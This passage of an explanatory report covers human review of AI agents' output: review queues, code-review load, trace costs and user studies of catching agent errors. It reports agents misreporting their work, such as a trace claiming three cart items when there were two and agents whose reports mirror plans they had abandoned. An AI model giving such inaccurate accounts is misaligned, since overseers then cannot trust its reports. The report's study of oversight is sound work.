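Copied text can become untrue over time. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied an intensive care unit at the same Oregon hospital, where the daily notes of residents (doctors in training) grew by 21% between 2017 and 2022. The copied share of those notes rose from 42% to 56%. A reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 notes with drug records, signed orders and scan reports, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. One note included a line copied from two days earlier stating that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours. Another said the team was stopping a drug that it had since restarted.

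Longer notes did not have more errors in total. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving, and extra text doesn't create omissions and may fix some. Outdated statements became more common as the copied share of the note rose, but the correlation was weak (0.22). Readers therefore have more reason to distrust a note that contains a lot of copied text than one that is merely long.

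The error count is uncertain because the software hid the typed and templated text from the reviewer, and some of the apparent omissions may have appeared there. Without that text, the study also can't show that copied text is less accurate than typed text.

An error in a note harms a patient only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it. Payne's team had a doctor rate 88 pairs of successive notes. Copying posed minimal or some risk in 26% of the pairs and major risk in none. One note had the surgeons operating "today" when they had operated the day before. That would confuse a reader, but most would probably notice the mistake.

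Grattan and colleagues cite studies that link heavy duplication to hospital readmissions and to infections caught in hospital. Sicker patients may account for some of that link, since they stay longer, accumulate more copied text and have more chances to catch an infection. Grattan and colleagues also cite more persuasive evidence that banning copy-paste reduced readmissions, although bans have not curbed copying for long. Rule and colleagues did not study patients' outcomes, which they say would take an experiment. The most worrying harm is that doctors miss something because the file is too long to read, and none of these four studies measured how often that happens.

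### When writing takes less time than reading

Until recently, the time it took to write a note put some limit on its length. An AI scribe weakens that limit by listening to the consultation and drafting the note. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), a scribe produced 44,589 words for 248 patients in about 41 minutes. At the study's average typing speed of 52 words a minute, typing them would have taken about 14 hours. The researchers estimated that reading them to check them would take 3.1 hours, more than four times as long as the scribe took to produce them. Doctors tended to add to the drafts rather than cut them, and the median note gained 50 words and lost none.

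Making notes easier to write doesn't always make them longer, however. Kanaparthy, Villuendas-Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, found two studies that reported length. Notes grew by 30 to 50 words among 12 dermatologists and by 542 characters among 19 frequent users in primary care. But Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, found that notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter, across 10,344 visits to a Stanford emergency department.

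All three groups used versions of the same product, so the difference may have more to do with what the notes were like before the scribe was introduced. Stanford's emergency notes were already long, averaging about 11,000 characters without a scribe, and the scribe's draft may have replaced text that doctors would otherwise have pasted in. The Stanford doctors also chose when to use the scribe, and they used it more for younger and less seriously ill patients. The researchers adjusted for age and severity, but some of the 690-character difference could still reflect simpler cases.

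AI scribes save doctors a modest amount of time. Preiksaitis and colleagues put the saving at 73 seconds of documentation per visit. A larger study compared 1,809 doctors who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't. The adopters saved about 16 minutes of note-taking per eight clinic hours, or roughly 10%, according to AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests*. Their work outside normal hours did not change significantly, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), doctors typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. But when the researchers compared notes by the same doctor, those written with AI took about as long to edit as the others. Reading the drafts may have taken up the time the doctors saved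 by typing less.

When writing takes little effort, reviewers also lose a clue they used to rely on. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that academic reviewers treated a thorough description as a sign of thorough work, which was reasonable while such descriptions took months to write. Now one author can produce more plausible papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle. Kostakos wants reviewers to disregard the writing almost entirely. That may go too far for a mathematical proof, where the text is most of the work, but the point about effort applies to an agent's narration. An agent can write five paragraphs about its checks almost as easily as one sentence, so the extra paragraphs aren't evidence that it checked more.

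### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose one person reviews the files that a company's agents produce. The reviewer has six hours a day for reading and needs half an hour per file, which makes 12 files a day. If 15 arrive each day, three are left over. After 20 working days there are 60 files waiting, and a new one will wait five days for its turn. In general:

files waiting = (daily arrivals − daily capacity) × number of days

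wait for a new file = files waiting ÷ daily capacity

Without more reviewers or fewer files, the reviewer can let the queue grow, read each file less thoroughly, or read only some of them.

| Files arriving each day | Delay: wait after 20 days | Shallower reading: time per file | Selection: share read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 15 | 5 days | 24 minutes | 80% |
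| 24 | 20 days | 15 minutes | 50% |
| 60 | 80 days | 6 minutes | 20% |

Reviewers can handle a temporary rush by putting off some of the reading and catching up later, although an emergency doctor can't do this. If material keeps arriving faster than reviewers can read it, the wait keeps getting longer.

Whether a reviewer should skim every file or read only some of them fully depends on how quickly faults show up. With 24 files a day, a reviewer who fully reads a random half will find about half the faults that a full reading of all 24 would reveal. Spending 15 minutes on every file is better if that is long enough to find more than half of those faults. It probably would be if the typical fault were an error message in the log, like the one about the charity's refunds file, but it might not be if the agent had misunderstood the whole task and then carried out the wrong one without errors.

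A reviewer who can tell which files are risky will do better by choosing those than by choosing at random. Reviewing only some of the files also leaves a record of which ones nobody has read. If reviewers rush through every file instead, their hurried approvals look the same as careful ones, so the company may go on believing that a person has properly checked everything.

### Code review at one company

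Within a year, code review at one software company became slower, shallower and more selective. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The researchers can't say how much of the doubling AI caused, and their estimates range from a 1.5-fold increase to all of it.

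The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The first effect was delay. The time within which 90% of merged changes went from first commit (the first saved piece of code) to completion rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026, but reviewers had not caught up. For changes that a person had commented on, the equivalent figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because the company was sending more changes to AI reviewers and automatic approval instead of the slow queue for human review.

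| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, even though they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the period. People commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310. But the number that went through without any human comment rose from about 61 to 245, and the number that no person reviewed at all rose from about 11 to 99.

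The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approvals without a comment roughly doubled, as you would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for close reading and handled everything else quickly. Some of those approvals may still have been careful, since a reviewer can study a sound change closely and have nothing to add.

After adjusting for size, AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to completion. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more questions but didn't find more that needed rewriting.

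The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-authored change developers were no more likely than usual to turn to fixing bugs rather than adding features. This gives some support to the view that much human code review was unnecessary. But reversals are a crude measure, because they miss undiscovered faults and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Automated reviewers were also checking most of the changes, so the result doesn't show that a company could drop human review without replacing it.

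He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Companies would then choose deliberately what goes unreviewed, instead of letting it happen when reviewers fall behind.

### A conference with twice as many papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in both 2025 and 2026. For 2027 its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The STOC list of submissions has 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with eight if there had been 800, and a paper usually needs more than one reader. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also grew, from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

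The STOC committee is concerned about the volume of submissions and about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding it. Reviewers may use language models, but several of the new rules apply to authors. Each author can submit at most five papers, under their own name, and must make them public. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work, which restores some of the effort that AI had taken out of writing a paper. The *Author Video Instructions* let AI help with the slides but require a human author to present them, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

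The videos could easily have made the reading problem worse, since watching all 1,665 would take nearly 700 hours. STOC therefore doesn't require reviewers to watch them, but reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A talk is much quicker to judge than a proof, and judging it suits a conference, where people come to hear authors explain their results and answer questions. But an important proof could lose its place to a minor result that was presented better, and a good talk doesn't show that the proof is correct.

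STOC describes the rules as experiments, and according to its *Call for Papers*, authors won't hear the decisions until 1 February 2027. Submissions exceeded the top of the committee's forecast range even with the limit of five per author, and there might have been more without it.

A similar rule for AI agents would have to apply to the people who use them. An agent can write another explanation in seconds, so asking for one only adds to the reading. A company could instead require the employee who submits an agent's work to explain it to a colleague in person, which would limit submissions to work that employees had taken the time to understand.

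## What does a full trace cost in tokens, money and delay?

An agent can write an explanation in seconds, but its user pays for every token. The price of a full trace depends mostly on how much the agent narrates and whether it has to keep rereading that narration as it works.

### Capturing the log

The charity's agent had to read the card statement to find the train payments, so it used those 4,000 or so tokens whether or not anyone kept a copy. Saving the copy takes no extra work from the model, and developers often get one without asking. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,265 sessions from 43 people using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which both save a log of each session by default. The providers encrypt the agents' reasoning in these files, so a reviewer can't read that part.

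Tracing software slows an agent down slightly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, found that recording every model call and tool call added 0.1% to the time a request took. Software that watches the whole operating system slows an agent more. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, tested two such programs with Claude Code on three tasks and found that it took between 1.7% and 8% longer than without them. These figures are averages of five runs, and an agent's run times vary, so the smallest differences may be noise. The slower program gave a fuller record, since it could link an agent to a script that the agent left behind and the computer ran an hour later.

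The Cloud Native Computing Foundation advises developers to send traces in the background so the agent never waits for an entry to be saved. But if the storage system fails, the agent keeps running and the entries are lost. A company that has to show its log is complete may therefore need to accept some delay.

### Writing narration and reading it again

A language model doesn't remember earlier steps. At each one, the surrounding software sends it the conversation so far, which is called its context. If narration stays in the context, the user pays once for the agent to write it and again each time the agent reads it. For a run of T steps with n tokens of narration at each:

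tokens written = T × n

delay in seconds = T × n ÷ tokens generated per second

tokens read again = up to n × T × (T − 1) ÷ 2

The third formula adds up the rereading. The agent rereads its first passage at T − 1 later steps and its second at T − 2, and it never rereads the last.

Suppose an agent takes 60 steps, narrates each in 150 tokens (about 110 words) and generates 60 tokens a second. It writes 9,000 tokens, which takes 150 seconds, and rereads up to 265,500 tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps would double the writing and the delay, but would roughly quadruple the rereading, to 1,071,000 tokens.

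These figures are plausible for an agent that narrates a lot. In the sessions Zhu's team studied, Codex typically generated about 61 tokens a second once visible output began. A session averaged just over 80 steps, though a single request took about nine. The median step produced 214 tokens, including reasoning and tool calls, so 150 tokens of added narration would make a typical step 70% longer.

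The rereading figure is a maximum because agents often shorten their context when it fills up, and because software can save narration to a file without sending it back to the model.

### What the narration costs

Providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed and cached. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $40 per million tokens written, $8 per million read and $0.20 per million read from the cache. The table applies these prices, and those of two cheaper models, to the 60-step example. The prices for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from Zhu and colleagues, and those for DeepSeek V3.2 come from Moghe and Chin's *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026).

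| Model | Writing 9,000 tokens | Rereading 265,500 tokens, all cached | Rereading them, none cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.36 | $0.05 | $2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.045 | $0.027 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.003 | No price given | $0.08 |

On Fable 5.2, the narration costs 41 cents with perfect caching and $2.48 with none. Real agents' costs are much closer to the lower figure. In Zhu's sessions, about 95.7% of the input came from the cache, and at that rate the narration would cost about 50 cents.

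Whether writing or rereading costs more depends on the length of the run. The two are equal when:

T = 1 + 2 × (price of writing a token ÷ price of reading one)

With Fable 5.2's cached price, rereading the narration overtakes writing it only after 401 steps. Without a cache, it does so after 11.

Zhu's team put the average step at 11 cents, so 60 steps would cost $6.60. At the prices of the Claude Opus models those developers used most, the narration would cost about 41 cents rather than 50, roughly 6% of the total. The average step also took 28 seconds, including tool time, so 60 steps would take 28 minutes and the narration would add about 9%. Those few extra minutes hardly matter if the agent is working overnight, but they do if someone is waiting for the answer.

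Narration is a small part of the bill because agents reread so much other text. In Zhu's data, agents reread about 119,000 tokens at the median step. Rereading accounted for 59.5% of the cost, compared with 11.2% for everything the agents wrote. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that input drove the cost of coding agents, even with caching.

Users wait mainly for the agent to write and for its tools to run, even though they pay mainly for what it reads. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models and found that generating text took 91% to 99% of the time the models spent working, because the cache made rereading quick.

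*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzed nearly a billion tokens from one engineer's ten weeks with Claude Code and found that the agent reread about 260 cached tokens for each one it wrote. The paper estimated that the work used about 250 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while a method that counts only output gave about 10 kilowatt-hours. Nobody has checked either method against metered electricity use for contexts this long, so the true figure is uncertain.

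They also found that the main log undercounted tokens when the agent handed a task to a helper agent, because it included only those from the helper's final model call. Across 106 such tasks, the log recorded about 6 million tokens, but the helpers had used nearly 60 million.

### When the writing is part of the work

The example counts all 9,000 tokens as a cost of documentation, but some of them may help the agent do the job. ISA 230's guidance says similarly that writing down a judgement improves an auditor's thinking.

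Moghe and Chin tested a system with and without a scratchpad, where the model could write private notes before committing to an answer. The test used 400 puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Removing the scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved from 57.5% to 51.75% and the cost per puzzle from 25 cents to 17. Across all 400 puzzles, the scratchpad therefore added $32 to the cost and produced 23 more correct answers, at about $1.39 each. Counting that $32 as the price of record-keeping would be misleading because the notes helped the system solve puzzles, even though they would also make the trace longer.

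Reasoning can also shorten a run. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan's team found that the model Gemma averaged 108.8 turns without reasoning and 18 with it. Without reasoning, Gemma often kept retrying the same kind of failed edit. The formulas above leave out this effect because they use the same number of steps with or without narration.

But these benefits come from thinking before acting, and not every instruction to write more brings them. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested a prescribed routine of researching, planning, implementing and verifying on 80 command-line tasks. At the low reasoning setting, the routine raised the cost by 56% and the model solved no more tasks. At the medium setting, the routine cost 6% more, and the model solved eight tasks it had failed without the routine but failed four it had solved. At the high setting, the routine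 cost 7% less, and the model gained five tasks and lost two. These gains are small enough to be luck, but the 56% increase is a reason to test a procedure before imposing it on every agent.

*Agent-Omit* (2026) reports that leaving out an agent's thoughts in the middle of a task saved tokens and improved accuracy, but leaving them out at the beginning or end did harm. The first thoughts often contain the plan, and without the last ones the agent had to work out again what it was doing. Bai and colleagues ran agents four times on each task and found that accuracy rose slightly between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files.

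A company can find out how much of its agents' narration is only documentation by turning the narration off for a sample of tasks. If the results don't get worse, the narration was for the reader, and the company should judge its cost by what the reader gains. An explanation written after the work is finished can't have improved that work, so it is nearly always documentation.

### Why cutting text doesn't always cut the bill

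Deleting old narration from the agent's context may save less than the formulas imply. A cache normally works only up to the first change in the text, so removing an early passage makes the server reprocess everything after it.

*Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calculated how dropping earlier reasoning would change the cost of recorded runs of a small open model. Dropping it cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it if the server could reuse the text the model had written, but 0.34 times as much if the server reused nothing. In a similar calculation, keeping just the latest five passages was the worst choice. It cost about four times as much as keeping everything, because the server had to reprocess the remaining text whenever an old passage dropped out. Deleting each passage straight away cost about the same as keeping it.

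Deletion can also change what the agent does next. When Wisznia's team reran four models without their earlier reasoning, the models' accuracy fell by 9 to 23 percentage points on a test that requires combining facts from several articles. On simulated science tasks, however, one model solved 20 of 88 without its earlier reasoning, up from 3 with it.

*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that deleting a random 10% of an agent's reasoning cut the total input by 60.5%, but deleting 20% cut it by only 44%. The agents made different choices after the deletions and took different numbers of steps, which affected the total far more than the removal of the text itself.

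Trimming tool results carries the same risk. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) cut the tool output reaching a coding agent by 38.4%, and the bill rose by 6.8%. Shortened results can lead an agent to look things up again or run more tests.

It may be better to shorten the context occasionally and keep the full history somewhere the agent can search. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent that never shortened its context read about twice as many tokens per run as one that did. Letting the agent look up its full history added at most an estimated 2.3% to the tokens it wrote. A company can therefore keep a complete record without paying for the agent to reread it at every step.

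### Storage and searching

Traces cost little to store. The ones Wang's team collected averaged 4.6 megabytes per request, and the largest was 27.5. A company that ran 1,000 such requests a day and kept each trace for six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, would have about 840 gigabytes stored at any time. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about $17 a month, or less than a tenth of a cent per request.

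Searchable storage costs more because a monitoring service has to process and index each trace. tianpan.co's *The Agent Trace That's Too Big to Debug* repeats industry reports that monitoring bills rise by 40% to 200% once companies start tracing agents, but gives no measurements to support them. The importance of such an increase also depends on the original bill, since doubling a small one may not matter. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) advises against saving every prompt and answer by default, mainly because holding so much text creates privacy and security risks.

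### The reader's time

The tianpan.co article describes an engineer who opens a trace of 40 tool calls and 200,000 tokens after something has gone wrong. That is about 150,000 words. An adult reading ordinary non-fiction manages about 238 words a minute, so:

reading time = 200,000 × 0.75 ÷ 238 = 630 minutes, or about ten and a half hours

The example is an illustration, but real traces can be long enough to cause the same problem. Yuan and colleagues tested agents on a set of difficult programming tasks, and the agents built up contexts averaging 69,000 to 80,000 tokens, which would take around four hours to read. These reading times are rough because much of a trace is code, file names and numbers, which contain fewer words per token than prose. A reader may also skip through a long table or spend ten minutes on one line of code.

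If the engineer's time costs $50 an hour, reading the 200,000-token trace once costs $525. A model could read it for $1.60 at Fable 5.2's uncached price, if the engineer were willing to rely on what it found. The 9,000 tokens of narration cost the agent's user only about 50 cents to produce, but a person would need 28 minutes to read them, which is worth about $24. The narration is worth reading if it saves the reader more than 28 minutes with the log. If nobody needs it, reading it wastes nearly 50 times as much money as producing it.

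Cheaper models reduce the money spent on a trace, which is a smaller problem than the delay. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, and DeepSeek V3.2 can write all the narration in the example for a third of a cent. The delay falls only if the model is also faster. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, which could cut the 150 seconds to 60, at twice the price per token.

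Storing a trace costs the same whichever model produced it, and so does having a person read it. Total spending on both may rise as models get cheaper, because companies will probably give agents more work.

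## Can people find an agent's mistakes by reading its trace?

Paying an engineer $525 to read a long trace makes sense only if the engineer finds the agent's mistakes. Researchers have recently begun to test whether people can do this. The most detailed work is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies with 12 people in each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft system in which a person supervises an agent working in a web browser. Its trace includes the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

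### The aquarium tickets

In the first study, each person supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year:

saving = 4 × price of one day's tickets − price of the passes

The agent needed only a few prices, but it often couldn't find the one for the older child. In six attempts it estimated that price instead. Three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. An estimate that is off by $5 changes the saving by $20. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price.

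Most people missed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State. The aquarium has separate prices for state residents, but visitors see them only if they tick a box, which the agent left unticked. Only two people noticed the assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. If residents paid $5 less for each of three tickets, the saving would change by $60.

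When the agent answered a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. The website's layout seems to have determined the agent's assumption, but someone reading only one of the traces would have had no reason to suspect this.

Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The researchers accepted default choices, such as non-resident prices, unless the participant had asked for something else, so the residency assumption can't explain those ten failures.

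People did better at ordering a pizza, where only one of nine attempts went wrong. The participant in that attempt had also asked for two side dishes, and believed the trace's report that three items were in the cart when there were only two. In a search for tuna appetisers on a recipe site, five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to a section of appetiser recipes whose heading was visible on the page.

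Nine of the 12 participants found the trace too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Many looked at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. Participants didn't always check when they noticed a problem. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

We can't tell from the ten failures how often readers miss errors, because participants were managing three tasks on an unfamiliar system, and some noticed a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it.

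### Three shorter versions

The second study tested reading more directly. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers gave them one of three summaries, with the full trace still available beside it:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short text with links to the screenshots that supported it
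- a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made

Each person judged three answers with each summary, two of them wrong and one right.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

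The order of the three designs is uncertain. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23. Each summary had its own questions, and those for the summary with requirements and assumptions may have been easier. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for both wrong answers in the citation group but for only one of the two in each of the other groups, which probably raised the citation group's score.

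People using the requirements and assumptions design also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, so some of that design's advantage may have come from the extra reading. On average, participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the designs for checking answers put it first.

### Why a sensible process is reassuring

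People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A flowchart of the charity's train-fare run would show why this is weak evidence. Its five boxes would be "open the card statement", "find the train payments", "check refunds", "enter the total" and "read it back". A careful bookkeeper would follow the same steps. But the agent never managed to open the refunds file, and the "check refunds" box would look the same if it had.

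Suppose an agent gets the right answer in 60 of 100 runs, and its process looks sensible in 57 of those 60 and in 32 of the 40 that go wrong. A reader who sees a sensible process should then put the chance of a right answer at 57 in 89, or 64%, barely higher than the 60% they started with. A strange process would be much more informative, because it would raise the chance of a wrong answer from 40% to 73% (8 in 11). The numbers are invented, but they show how reading about the process can expose a bad method without establishing that the agent carried out a good one properly.

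Participants did catch some bad methods this way. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that several people with children had recommended, and one participant rejected its answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children.

Seeing evidence on the screen also reassured participants. One accepted a wrong answer because the information they would have relied on was there. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but hadn't opened all the screenshots. The requirements and assumptions countered this reassurance by drawing attention to what the agent had failed to find and what it had decided without asking. One participant said the other two summaries gave an impression of confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

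### A better display, and more confidence in wrong answers

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and tested this new display with 12 new people. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Every participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four answers and the ordinary trace for the other four, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

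The researchers reported their results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary:

effect size = (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation

When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, a difference of −41 seconds. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives an effect size of −0.66, or −0.65 after a small correction for sample size. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whether positive or negative.

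| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements were of right answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected.

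The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people's confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so feeling unsure was a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so telling reviewers to look again whenever they felt unsure would have helped much less.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

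### How much weight can these studies bear?

Twelve people are too few to settle much. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have been faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every judgement as independent even though the same people made several.

All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so people who know less about agents might do worse. Participants in the third study could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. Few people would do that for every routine job, and one participant admitted that they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

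The agents in the second study ran on GPT-4o and those in the third on GPT-5, and newer models are better than both. A current agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody knows whether the remaining ones would be easier or harder to spot.

A larger experiment also found misplaced confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks the researchers planted a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch, but they had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. People fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They missed it in the other 43 tasks, and handed in 34 of those with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5.

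In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the required tests. But a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence of the fault in only 35, and in five of those people misread the evidence. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the bill should come to zero. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

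This experiment tested how people review short pieces of code, so it doesn't show how they would handle a long trace. The faults also varied greatly in difficulty. People fixed one fault in 8% of cases and another in 75%. But the experiment makes it less likely that overconfidence was specific to Magentic-UI's display.

### What developers do in practice

Developers who use agents every day often don't read the trace. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 such developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers put effort into setting limits for the agent, agreeing a plan with it and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, and when they did look at its log or reasoning, they usually just glanced at it.

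To get through the review, they relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know

Trusting the plan is risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents that had abandoned most of a plan still tended to write reports that resembled it. One developer looked at the plan and the end result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Another skimmed to see whether the agent's work matched its explanation, but this can't reveal a mistake in the explanation itself. A third had reviewed every line of a feature and thought the code "looked legit" before releasing it, but it was written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

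Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these shortcuts are necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made a quick look at the process more reasonable. Some did read closely, including one who approved every line of code for serious projects because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how the code worked.

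In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four engineers at a company in the Philippines who asked an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers studied the request and the plan carefully, but their attention faded once the agent began producing long stretches of text. Two looked away from the screen, and a third said "I'm not reading all of that," which became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

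This is weaker evidence of bad reviewing than it sounds. A person can judge a script without counting its functions, and the agent eventually produced the right spreadsheet. One engineer noticed that an early version was wrong and kept clarifying the instructions until it was right. The study covered four people and one task, so it is most useful as a description of when they stopped reading.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 67% said they checked the agent's reasoning, logs or record of actions. However, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the reasoning because they were tired, short of time or had too much information. Both can be true, since someone can check traces regularly and still skip many of them, but people may also overstate how much they read. About 58% still wanted a lasting log.

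### Is length the problem?

Shortening the trace can't be enough to make people catch an agent's mistakes, because people missed errors with the full trace, with all three summaries, and with a display that took them straight to the relevant passages. Length does clearly discourage reading, though, and the dilution effect suggests that irrelevant detail might also weaken a reader's response to a real warning sign.

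Some of the mistakes would have been hard to find in a trace of any length. The person who wanted two side dishes read the relevant line, but it was false, so they needed to look in the cart to find the mistake. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents and heard that traces often describe what an agent claims to have done without evidence that anyone can check.

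Better evidence can make bugs much easier to find. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates looked for bugs in the software that runs coding agents. Those with ordinary log files found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts, while those with an interactive display found it in 6 of 10. In one case, a tool had returned a success message without changing the code. People using the display could tell because it showed the actual code changes after each step.

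The groups were tiny, and everyone knew there was a bug to find, while a reviewer usually doesn't know that. When the same people answered general questions about what an agent had done, the display made little difference, with median scores of 67% with it and 64% without. So its advantage in finding the bug probably came from showing the state of the code, as well as from making the log easier to search.

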